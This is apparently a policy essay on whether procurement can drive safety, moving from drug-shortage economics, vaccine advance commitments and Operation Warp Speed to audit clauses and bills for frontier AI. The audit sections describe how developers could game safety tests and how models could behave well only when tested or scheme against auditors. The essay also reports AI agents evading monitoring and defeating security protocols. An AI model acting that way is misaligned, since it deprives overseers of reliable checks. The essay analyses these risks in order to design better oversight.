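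Better information would not fully solve this, because the buyer pays only part of the cost of a shortage. Suppose a purchasing organization needs 100,000 vials and can get them from a more reliable factory for 50 cents more each, or an extra $50,000. The better factory reduces the chance of a shortage by ten percentage points, and a shortage would cost patients, hospitals and insurers $1 million in total. On average, the reliable factory prevents $100,000 of harm, which is more than the extra cost. But if the purchasing organization would bear only $200,000 of the $1 million, the reliable factory would save it only $20,000 on average, so it will choose the cheaper one.

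The FDA team examined 163 drugs that ran short between 2013 and 2017. In 62% of cases, manufacturing or quality problems came first. The team also compared the drugs with similar ones that stayed in supply, and found that 86 had been doing badly as products before they ran short:

| Before the shortage | The 86 drugs | Similar drugs with no shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly change in revenue | −12.9% | −3.3% |
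| Yearly change in price | −2.5% | +2.9% |
| Share of the company's total revenue | 0.16% | 0.34% |

The other 77 drugs showed no such decline, so falling prices can't explain every shortage. The figures also show only a correlation, and a company might neglect a drug because doctors are losing interest in it. But they fit the argument about incentives, and so do the contracts, which the FDA team said resulted in a "race to the bottom". Manufacturers told the team that some contracts let a purchasing organization leave as soon as a rival offered a lower price, while penalties for failing to deliver were often weak.

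Shortages did not correct themselves as a textbook would predict. Only 18% of the drugs had a large and lasting price rise, and only 30% returned to their earlier sales volume within a year, or by the end of the shortage if that came sooner. On average, three more companies were allowed to sell each drug but chose not to.

All of these manufacturers had to meet the FDA's rules on good manufacturing practice. The rules set a minimum, and inspectors look for violations but don't grade how far a factory exceeds it. Reliable supply depends partly on work above that minimum, such as replacing ageing equipment early and keeping a spare production line, but hospitals don't pay for this work.

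Wosinska's *Drug shortages* (Brookings, 2024) compares generic injectables with generic tablets and branded injectables. Generic tablets face similar price pressure but run short less often, because they are simpler to make and companies can increase production faster. Branded injectables are at least as hard to make as generic ones, but their high margins make halted production expensive, so their makers invest in quality and spare capacity. The worst shortages therefore occur among drugs that are both hard to make and sold at thin margins.

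The FDA team had proposed a rating system so that buyers could recognize and reward well-run factories. Wosinska was more doubtful that information alone would be enough. She wrote that much of the information hospitals would need to judge reliability already exists, but they hardly use it because they are reluctant to pay more than the lowest price.

Drug shortages have eased but not ended. Becker's Hospital Review's *New drug shortages hit 20-year low* reports 89 new shortages in 2025, the fewest since 2006. Yet AJMC (2026) reports that 227 shortages were active in the second quarter of 2026, down from a record 323 in early 2024. The average shortage now lasts more than five years (Pharmacy Times, *Drug Shortages Are Declining, But Persistent Supply Chain Vulnerabilities Continue to Threaten*, 2026). In October, *Cancer drug shortages worsen* (Jeffries, 2026) attributed the latest shortages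 to disruptions at Pfizer and higher demand, so buyers' habits are only part of the explanation.

### Paying for vaccines before they exist

Buyers can also influence which products companies develop. Amy Finkelstein's *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004) studies this using three US policy changes that made some vaccines more profitable. In 1986 Congress created a compensation fund that protected makers of certain childhood vaccines from lawsuits. In 1991 the government's health advisers recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, began to cover flu vaccination.

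Finkelstein compared the diseases these policies affected with similar diseases they didn't. New vaccine trials for the affected diseases rose about 2.5-fold. She found no clear increase in earlier-stage research, which suggests that companies moved candidates they already had into trials. Higher expected profit was enough to increase trials, even though none of the three policies specified what kind of vaccine to develop.

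Outsiders can rarely make such a comparison for frontier AI, because the leading American developers nearly all sell to the same government.

In an advance market commitment, funders promise sales for a product that meets their specification. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation set aside $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. The vaccine then in use in rich countries didn't cover some of the strains that killed many children in Africa and Asia. The donors therefore published a target product profile, which required a vaccine to cover the strains behind at least 60% of serious cases in its target region and to include types 1, 5 and 14. The existing vaccine didn't qualify because it lacked types 1 and 5.

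A company whose vaccine met the profile and won prequalification could sign a ten-year supply agreement. Gavi and the recipient countries would pay at most $3.50 a dose, and the donors' fund added another $3.50 for the early doses. Each company's share of the fund depended on how much it promised to supply towards a target of 200 million doses a year. A company that promised 30 million, or 15% of the target, could earn 15% of the fund ($225 million), spread over roughly its first 64 million doses.

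GSK and Pfizer signed the first agreements in 2010, but their vaccines were already on sale or in late development when the commitment took effect, so the commitment can't have caused the vaccines' invention. It more plausibly gave the companies a reason to build enough capacity to supply poor countries. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, argued that the donors paid too much.

The commitment rewarded quality more precisely than most contracts do because the donors could specify in advance which strains mattered, and laboratories could check whether a vaccine covered them. But it gave companies no reward for exceeding the profile, so a vaccine against 90% of serious cases would have earned the same subsidy per dose as one against 60%, even though countries might have preferred the more protective vaccine. Like any incomplete contract, it also depended on the buyer knowing which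 requirements to set.

### Covid-19 vaccines

In May 2020 the US government launched Operation Warp Speed to get Covid-19 vaccines to the public quickly. It signed contracts for hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work. In July it agreed to buy 100 million doses from Pfizer for $1.95 billion, but it would pay only for doses delivered after the FDA had authorized the vaccine. With other companies, the government also paid for trials or factories during development.

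Much of the time saved came from vaccine developers doing steps in parallel that companies usually do in sequence. They planned large trials while small ones were still running and produced doses before they had results. This would normally be reckless for a business, because the doses are worthless if the trial fails. Advance purchases and direct funding moved much of that risk to the government. If a vaccine failed, the government would lose money, but no patient outside the trials would have received it.

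The main safety steps remained. Companies tested doses on small groups and then ran randomized trials with about 44,000 people for Pfizer and 30,000 for Moderna. Independent boards watched for harm, and FDA staff examined the data. The FDA said it expected a vaccine to prevent at least 50% of cases. Of the 170 cases in Pfizer's trial, 162 were in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccinated group, so the vaccine was about 95% effective.

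The FDA did shorten the follow-up period. It granted emergency authorization once half the trial participants had been followed for at least two months after their last dose, while Pfizer's full approval in August 2021 was based on longer follow-up. President Trump had spoken of a vaccine before the election on 3 November 2020, and White House officials resisted the two-month standard because it made that almost impossible. The FDA published the standard anyway in October and authorized Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December.

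A large order didn't guarantee authorization. The US government agreed to pay AstraZeneca up to $1.2 billion towards 300 million doses. The company's American trial stopped for about six weeks while a participant's illness was investigated, and the vaccine never received US authorization, though many other countries used it.

Trials could miss very rare side effects. In April 2021, US health officials paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after six reports of a rare and dangerous clotting disorder among nearly seven million people who had received it. At that rate, about 0.02 cases would be expected in a trial that vaccinated 22,000 people. A longer trial of the same size would almost certainly have missed the disorder too. Officials found it by reviewing doctors' reports of illnesses after vaccination.

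### How far the comparison with AI holds

The buyer of Covid-19 vaccines wanted them quickly but could not decide alone that they were good enough. The Pentagon can largely make that decision alone for an AI model, because it can waive many of its own testing rules. Civilian officials may see some models before release, but no American agency has to approve a frontier model's behaviour the way the FDA approves a medicine. An advance purchase like the one for Pfizer's vaccine would therefore be riskier for AI, because the department that wanted the product could also relax the condition for payment.

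Prequalification depends on regulators as well. *Do we need prequalification of AI as a medical device to drive equitable adoption* asks whether WHO should extend its programme to medical AI, and explains that prequalification supports national regulation without replacing it. General-purpose models usually have no national approval to build on, so whoever ran such a programme for them would have to do the regulator's work first.

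Generic injectables show the limits of regulation. The FDA could shut a dangerous factory, but that power did not make hospitals pay for reliability above the legal minimum. If Congress created a regulator for frontier AI, buyers' requirements would still affect everything above the minimum it set.

Frontier AI is economically more like branded drugs than generics. Developers compete mainly on what their models can do, and a leading developer loses a lot of money if its product stops working, so it has good reason to invest in reliable service. Wosinska's comparison suggests that this incentive is strong, but the incentive is to protect customers from interruptions, and it does little for people who aren't customers.

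People also agree more easily on what counts as harm in medicine. Two doctors who examine the same patient will usually agree on whether he has a blood clot, even if people disagree about how much risk to accept from a vaccine. AI buyers can count some failures in a similar way, such as wrong answers about who qualifies for a benefit, but they have no comparable count for a model's "objectivity". Researchers also can't run a trial that waits for a catastrophe, so they have to test for warning signs, and they disagree about which ones matter.

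Finally, a vaccine stays the same long enough for someone to study it. WHO's standard review takes nine months, but a frontier model earns most of its money in about six. Even the three-month version of the review would take up half of that time.

Flu vaccine regulation suggests a possible way round this. Manufacturers change the strains almost every year, and the FDA doesn't ask for a new effectiveness trial each time because the production process stays the same and regulators have decades of experience with it. A buyer could similarly examine how a developer trains and tests its models, then check each new version more lightly. But a new flu strain changes a vaccine in a narrow and familiar way, while retraining can change a model's behaviour on subjects the developer didn't mean to affect.

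## Could buyers require safety instead?

Large buyers have mostly asked frontier developers for speed, new models and wide rights of use. Some researchers and lawmakers want these buyers to require safety too. To win a contract, a developer might have to pass an independent audit or report dangerous behaviour within a few days. A buyer can set such requirements without waiting for Congress to regulate the whole industry. But this works only if someone can define what safety requires, the buyer can check that developers comply, and developers accept the terms rather than give up the contract. It protects people other than the buyer only if developers also make the resulting changes to models they sell to other customers.

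*Frontier AI Auditing* has one of the most detailed versions of the proposal. It recommends that governments require audits when they buy AI, with the strongest requirements for fields such as health and defence. The buyer would specify which risks the audit must cover, how thorough it must be and what accreditation the auditor needs. Governments would also require frontier developers to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI-related risks. An insurer that may have to pay for an accident has a reason to examine the developer first and charge careful developers less. According to the paper, insurance would probably work better for everyday failures than for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Several contributors work for organizations that would gain business from such rules because they test or insure AI.

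### Putting safety into a tender

*Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, explains how a defence ministry could write safety requirements into a tender. Its author, Anke Allenhöfer, is a lawyer at a defence technology company and a reserve officer in the German army. She argues that developers choose training data, software design and testing methods early, and that changing them later is difficult and expensive. A ministry that wants to influence those choices therefore has to state its requirements before it awards the contract.

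Allenhöfer divides the requirements into two kinds. Compliance with the laws of war would be mandatory, assessed against criteria that officials can check, and a product that failed would be disqualified. Qualities such as robustness and traceability would earn extra points. The contract would also require the supplier to accept a new review whenever the system changed substantially, and to fix any problems the review found.

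Extra points for safety help only if there are enough of them. Suppose a ministry gives up to 30 points for fast delivery and up to 10 for robustness. One developer scores 30 and 2, while a slower, more careful rival scores 20 and 10. The faster developer wins 32 to 30. If robustness were worth up to 20 points and each developer earned the same share of them as before, the careful developer would win 40 to 34.

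A buyer can fairly easily specify some parts of safety, such as who may have access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), how long a developer must keep its logs, or how soon it must report a theft. How a model behaves is harder to specify, and buyers can copy little from the law. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, existing rules generally require a company to have a safety policy but set few standards for how good it must be. An auditor who checks only whether a company follows its own policy would pass a company that follows a weak policy perfectly.

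### A sample requirement

Suppose the Pentagon put this sentence into its contracts:

> Before the department uses a new model, an independent auditor must test it on at least 1,000 tasks and confirm that the model never tried to disable or evade monitoring.

The sentence addresses a real danger. In September 2026, the California governor's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cited AI agents that had worked to defeat their developers' security protocols and hack other companies, in some cases undetected for months. The sentence also looks strict because it includes a number, requires an outside auditor and allows no failures.

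A developer could still meet this requirement without making its model any safer. The requirement doesn't specify the tasks, so the auditor could ask for 1,000 summaries of short documents, which give a model no reason to evade anything. It doesn't specify which version to test, so the developer could submit the model before a last round of training that changes its behaviour. It covers only a "new model", so the developer could call its next release an "update" and skip the audit. And if the developer saw the tasks in advance, it could train the model on them.

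Even an honest test could miss misbehavior that is rare per task but frequent in heavy use. If a model completes 1,000 realistic tasks without trying to evade monitoring, the auditor can be about 95% confident that it would try in fewer than 3 of every 1,000 similar tasks. A department that gave the model 100,000 such tasks a day could still face up to 300 attempts daily.

A better clause would require the auditor to choose realistic tasks and keep them secret, test the version the department will use, and repeat the test after any significant change to the model or its instructions. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that developers promise not to keep the test questions or train on them, and that auditors plant recognizable data among the questions so they can detect a breach. Auditors should be free to widen their inquiry, because a narrow one lets a company meet commitments "in form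 but not in substance".

Each of these additions takes time. If a full audit took three weeks, it would use up most of the 30 days within which the Pentagon wants a new model running. The clause would still miss a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. The paper warned in January 2026 that auditors would eventually have to plan for models that scheme to undermine the results.

### Who would do the checking

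The Pentagon could hardly check compliance with a safety clause on its own, because the division responsible for assessing its AI had only three staff in February 2026. It would have to rely on outside auditors.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance so that buyers know how much they can learn from an audit. The first matches the best current practice, in which auditors depend heavily on what the company gives them. At the second, auditors see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. The paper recommends the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company at the fourth level, but nobody yet knows how to do audits at the third or fourth. A small change, such as switching off one safety feature, can have large consequences and be very hard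 for an outsider to find.

So no supplier today could meet a buyer's demand for one of the top two levels. The paper warns that impossible demands encourage people to cut corners. It also calls for alternatives to the usual practice of companies paying their own auditors, which is behind some of the complaints about cloud certification. Auditors are also usually much smaller than the companies they examine, and one that fears a lawsuit over a critical report may turn down the riskiest systems, which most need an audit.

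California is trying to build up the AI auditing profession by law. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that one law signed in September creates a framework for independent organizations that assess AI models for safety, and another creates a state registry of AI auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom gave the state until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for the safety organizations, and the registry is due in December 2027. Until the registry is available, buyers have no California list of accredited auditors to choose from.

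### Whether suppliers would stay

A frontier developer would probably accept a cheap safety requirement, such as a $5 million audit to qualify for a $200 million contract. An audit that delayed a public release would be much more expensive, because a delay of about five weeks could cost OpenAI as much in sales as the ceiling of its Pentagon agreement. The developer would do better to release the model on time and give the government an audited version later.

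Developers sometimes refuse a buyer's terms. Anthropic lost its Pentagon business over two restrictions it would not give up, and some contractors warned the General Services Administration that they might look for government work outside its contracts. Neither case involved a safety requirement, but both suggest that suppliers will leave if the terms are bad enough. A developer that objected to showing auditors its training methods might also leave.

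A buyer may waive its own rules when it needs a product that doesn't meet them, as some buyers of vaccines and cloud services did. The Pentagon has reduced this problem by signing up several suppliers. If one refused an audit and two others accepted, the department could enforce the requirement and still have a model to use.

But the Pentagon also has to want the requirement. A contracting officer who held up a purchase for an audit would go against Hegseth's orders to move fast. For now, the main pressure for safety conditions on military purchases comes from Congress.

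### The bills in Congress

In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes its main terms. The Pentagon would have 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. Each company would have to tell the department, among other things:

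- what its security practices are and who has access to its model weights and training
- about any unauthorized access to its models or data, or sabotage of them
- about past cases in which a model got round its safeguards or acted without a prompt

The company would have to certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate and complete. It would have to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours, and a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour within seven days of discovering that the problem was "material".

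These terms are more specific than most earlier safety demands on frontier developers, and officials can check whether a report met its deadline. But a supplier could use the word "material" to delay reporting. If engineers notice that a model has switched off a monitor, and the company spends two months deciding whether that is material, it can report nine weeks after the event and still claim to have met the deadline. The $100 million threshold also needs a definition. The 2025 prototype agreements easily exceed it if the government counts their ceilings, but OpenAI's agreement was far below it in March 2026 if the government counts money obligated.

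The bill also sets no minimum level of safety. A developer could keep its contract after 50 cases of a model evading its safeguards, as long as it reported them on time. Still, the Pentagon would learn about faults it might otherwise never hear of, and officials who had read the reports would find it harder to call the model ready.

Gillibrand had tried a broader approach on 2 June, when she introduced the U.S. Senate bill *S. 4656* (2026), which went to the Armed Services Committee. According to her office, the bill required the same 72-hour and seven-day reports, as well as written approval from a senior official before the military used "high-consequence" AI, such as systems that help choose targets. The approval requirement would bind the military's own staff, and a developer could not satisfy it by filing paperwork.

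Some of these ideas entered the committee's defence bill for fiscal year 2027, which it approved that month by 18 votes to 9. *Gillibrand Highlights Wins In FY2027 Defense Bill* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, lists a duty to report attempts to steal or compromise models that the Pentagon uses, a ban on using AI to launch nuclear weapons, and limits on using AI for domestic surveillance. The Pentagon would also have to plan how to test its AI for biosecurity risks. Gillibrand voted against the bill for other reasons, including its cost and the war with Iran.

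Representative Ronny Jackson offered a milder proposal in the House. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (House Rules Committee, 2026) would have the Pentagon advise AI contractors on how to guard against spies and disloyal staff. Under its explicit terms, contractors would not have to follow any of the advice, so it isn't a purchase requirement, although officials could later copy parts of it into one.

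*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the House had passed its defence bill and the Senate's version had got through committee. The two chambers still had to agree on one text. The Banks-Gillibrand bill was a separate proposal and had not become law.

### From purchasing to law in California

California tried purchasing first. On 30 March 2026, Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-5-26* gave two state departments until 28 July to recommend certifications that "may be incorporated" into state contracts. In the order, Newsom called public purchasing one of the most powerful tools governments have "to shape market behavior", according to Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order’s Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up*.

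Under Newsom's executive order, suppliers would have to attest to and explain their safeguards, according to Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026), which calls the order "legally modest". The safeguards concern illegal content, such as sexual images of children, as well as harmful bias and violations of civil rights. These are important, but a developer could have all of them and still sell a model that helps people make biological weapons. According to Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), the order also has no force of law and doesn't tell agencies to re-examine existing contracts.

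The Government Contractor (2026), a legal newsletter, predicted in May that California's terms would affect companies' AI policies nationally or even globally. That is plausible for written policies, which a company can easily apply everywhere, but no frontier developer is publicly known to have changed a model because of the order. An attestation would be weak evidence of such a change, because a company with good practices can sign without improving anything, as the federal software form showed.

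In his September order, Newsom then asked for recommendations on rules for the whole industry, including auditors who would work inside the large developers' laboratories, a "kill switch" for frontier models, and wider duties to report incidents. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the resulting proposals for legislation on 18 November. The state would set baseline standards, require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors. These rules would apply even to developers that sell nothing to California. The European Union also relies mainly on a law, the AI Act, to bind developers.

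### Whether other customers would benefit

A requirement is more likely to help other customers if a developer can't easily meet it for one buyer alone. A rule about a model's answers can lead to a separate government version, as happened with Claude Gov, which refuses less often. A rule about guarding model weights is harder to limit to one buyer, since a developer that trains one model for everyone has only one set of weights to protect. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors examine a whole company, including the models it uses internally and how it makes safety decisions. If the Pentagon required that kind of audit, the public would benefit from most of what the developer fixed.

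Allenhöfer expects a similar effect if several large military buyers adopt comparable criteria, because manufacturers would find it simpler to build one product that satisfies them all. She compares this to the "Brussels effect", in which companies follow European rules worldwide to avoid making separate versions. Her argument fits arms makers, whose main customers are governments, better than it fits frontier developers, who earn far more from private companies.

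American cars offer a precedent. In 1964 Congress told the General Services Administration to set safety standards for the cars that federal agencies bought. The agency asked for features such as padded dashboards, a braking system with a backup, and steering columns that absorb the force of a crash. Manufacturers soon put several of these features on ordinary cars too. In 1966 Congress passed a law to regulate the safety of all new cars, and the first national standards drew on the agency's list. Purchasing was only one cause of these changes, because manufacturers were also responding to public anger about road deaths and to Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*.

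In the mid-1980s the same agency ordered several thousand Ford Tempos with a driver's airbag, when hardly any American cars had one. The order gave Ford a guaranteed customer and experience making airbags in quantity. But the Transportation Department had already told manufacturers in 1984 to phase in airbags or automatic seat belts on all new cars, so the order explains little of the later spread of airbags to private buyers' cars.

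The government had an easier job with cars than it would have with AI. An inspector can see whether a car has an airbag, and a manufacturer can't quickly change a car to pass one particular crash test the way a developer could train a model to pass a particular safety test. The history still suggests that a buyer's requirement can be a useful way to try out a standard on a small scale before lawmakers apply it to everyone.

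### Contracts or laws

*Frontier AI Auditing* argues that purchase requirements are not enough. Some developers sell nothing to governments, and others could avoid the audit by doing the same, though their models might be just as dangerous to the public. Pressure from companies, investors and insurers may not persuade these developers to be audited. The paper presents purchase requirements as a starting point and discusses making audits compulsory for every developer above a certain threshold.

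Tillipman objects more generally to what she calls "regulation by contract" because it lacks the public debate and durability of a law. She adds that ending a contract is a poor way to enforce it, because by then the forbidden conduct has already happened and the only remedy is to withdraw the technology entirely.

Part of her criticism applies less to safety requirements. She was mainly concerned with suppliers that try to restrain the government, and a supplier usually has to keep working during a dispute. If the government demands safety, it can refuse delivery or withhold payment until the supplier complies. But it can also decide not to enforce the clause. If an agency quietly waived an audit to get a model sooner, the supplier would have no reason to complain, and the people the audit was meant to protect would have no contract to sue under.

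Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, argues that only legislation can outlast a change of supplier or president. He wrote about Anthropic's limits on surveillance and weapons, but his point applies to safety too. A purchase requirement set by one administration can disappear under the next, as the software security form did in January 2026. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor can withdraw California's purchasing order. The laws Newsom signed on auditors will remain unless the legislature changes them. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, also wants Congress to set the limits on military AI, through law and oversight rather than private deals (*Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, ITIF, 2026).

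Congress has been slow to pass such laws. In August 2026 the FRONTIER Act, a general bill on advanced AI, was still waiting for a committee to work through its text. Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the committee to do this in September. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, he also hoped to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). A buyer could have added a containment clause to its next contract within weeks.

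Congress can also combine the two methods by ordering agencies to set safety conditions, as it did for cars in 1964 and as Banks and Gillibrand propose for military AI. Lawmakers would debate the requirement in public, and a defence secretary could not drop it by memo. It would still not cover developers that don't sell to the government, and a badly written test would be harder to correct. Rozenshtein himself wants a future president to be free to stop using a supplier's models, and gives xAI as an example. A law could preserve that freedom by requiring an independent audit while letting officials choose the supplier and update the tests. If the law instead specified the sample clause's 1,000 tasks, developers would know exactly which tasks to prepare for until Congress changed them.
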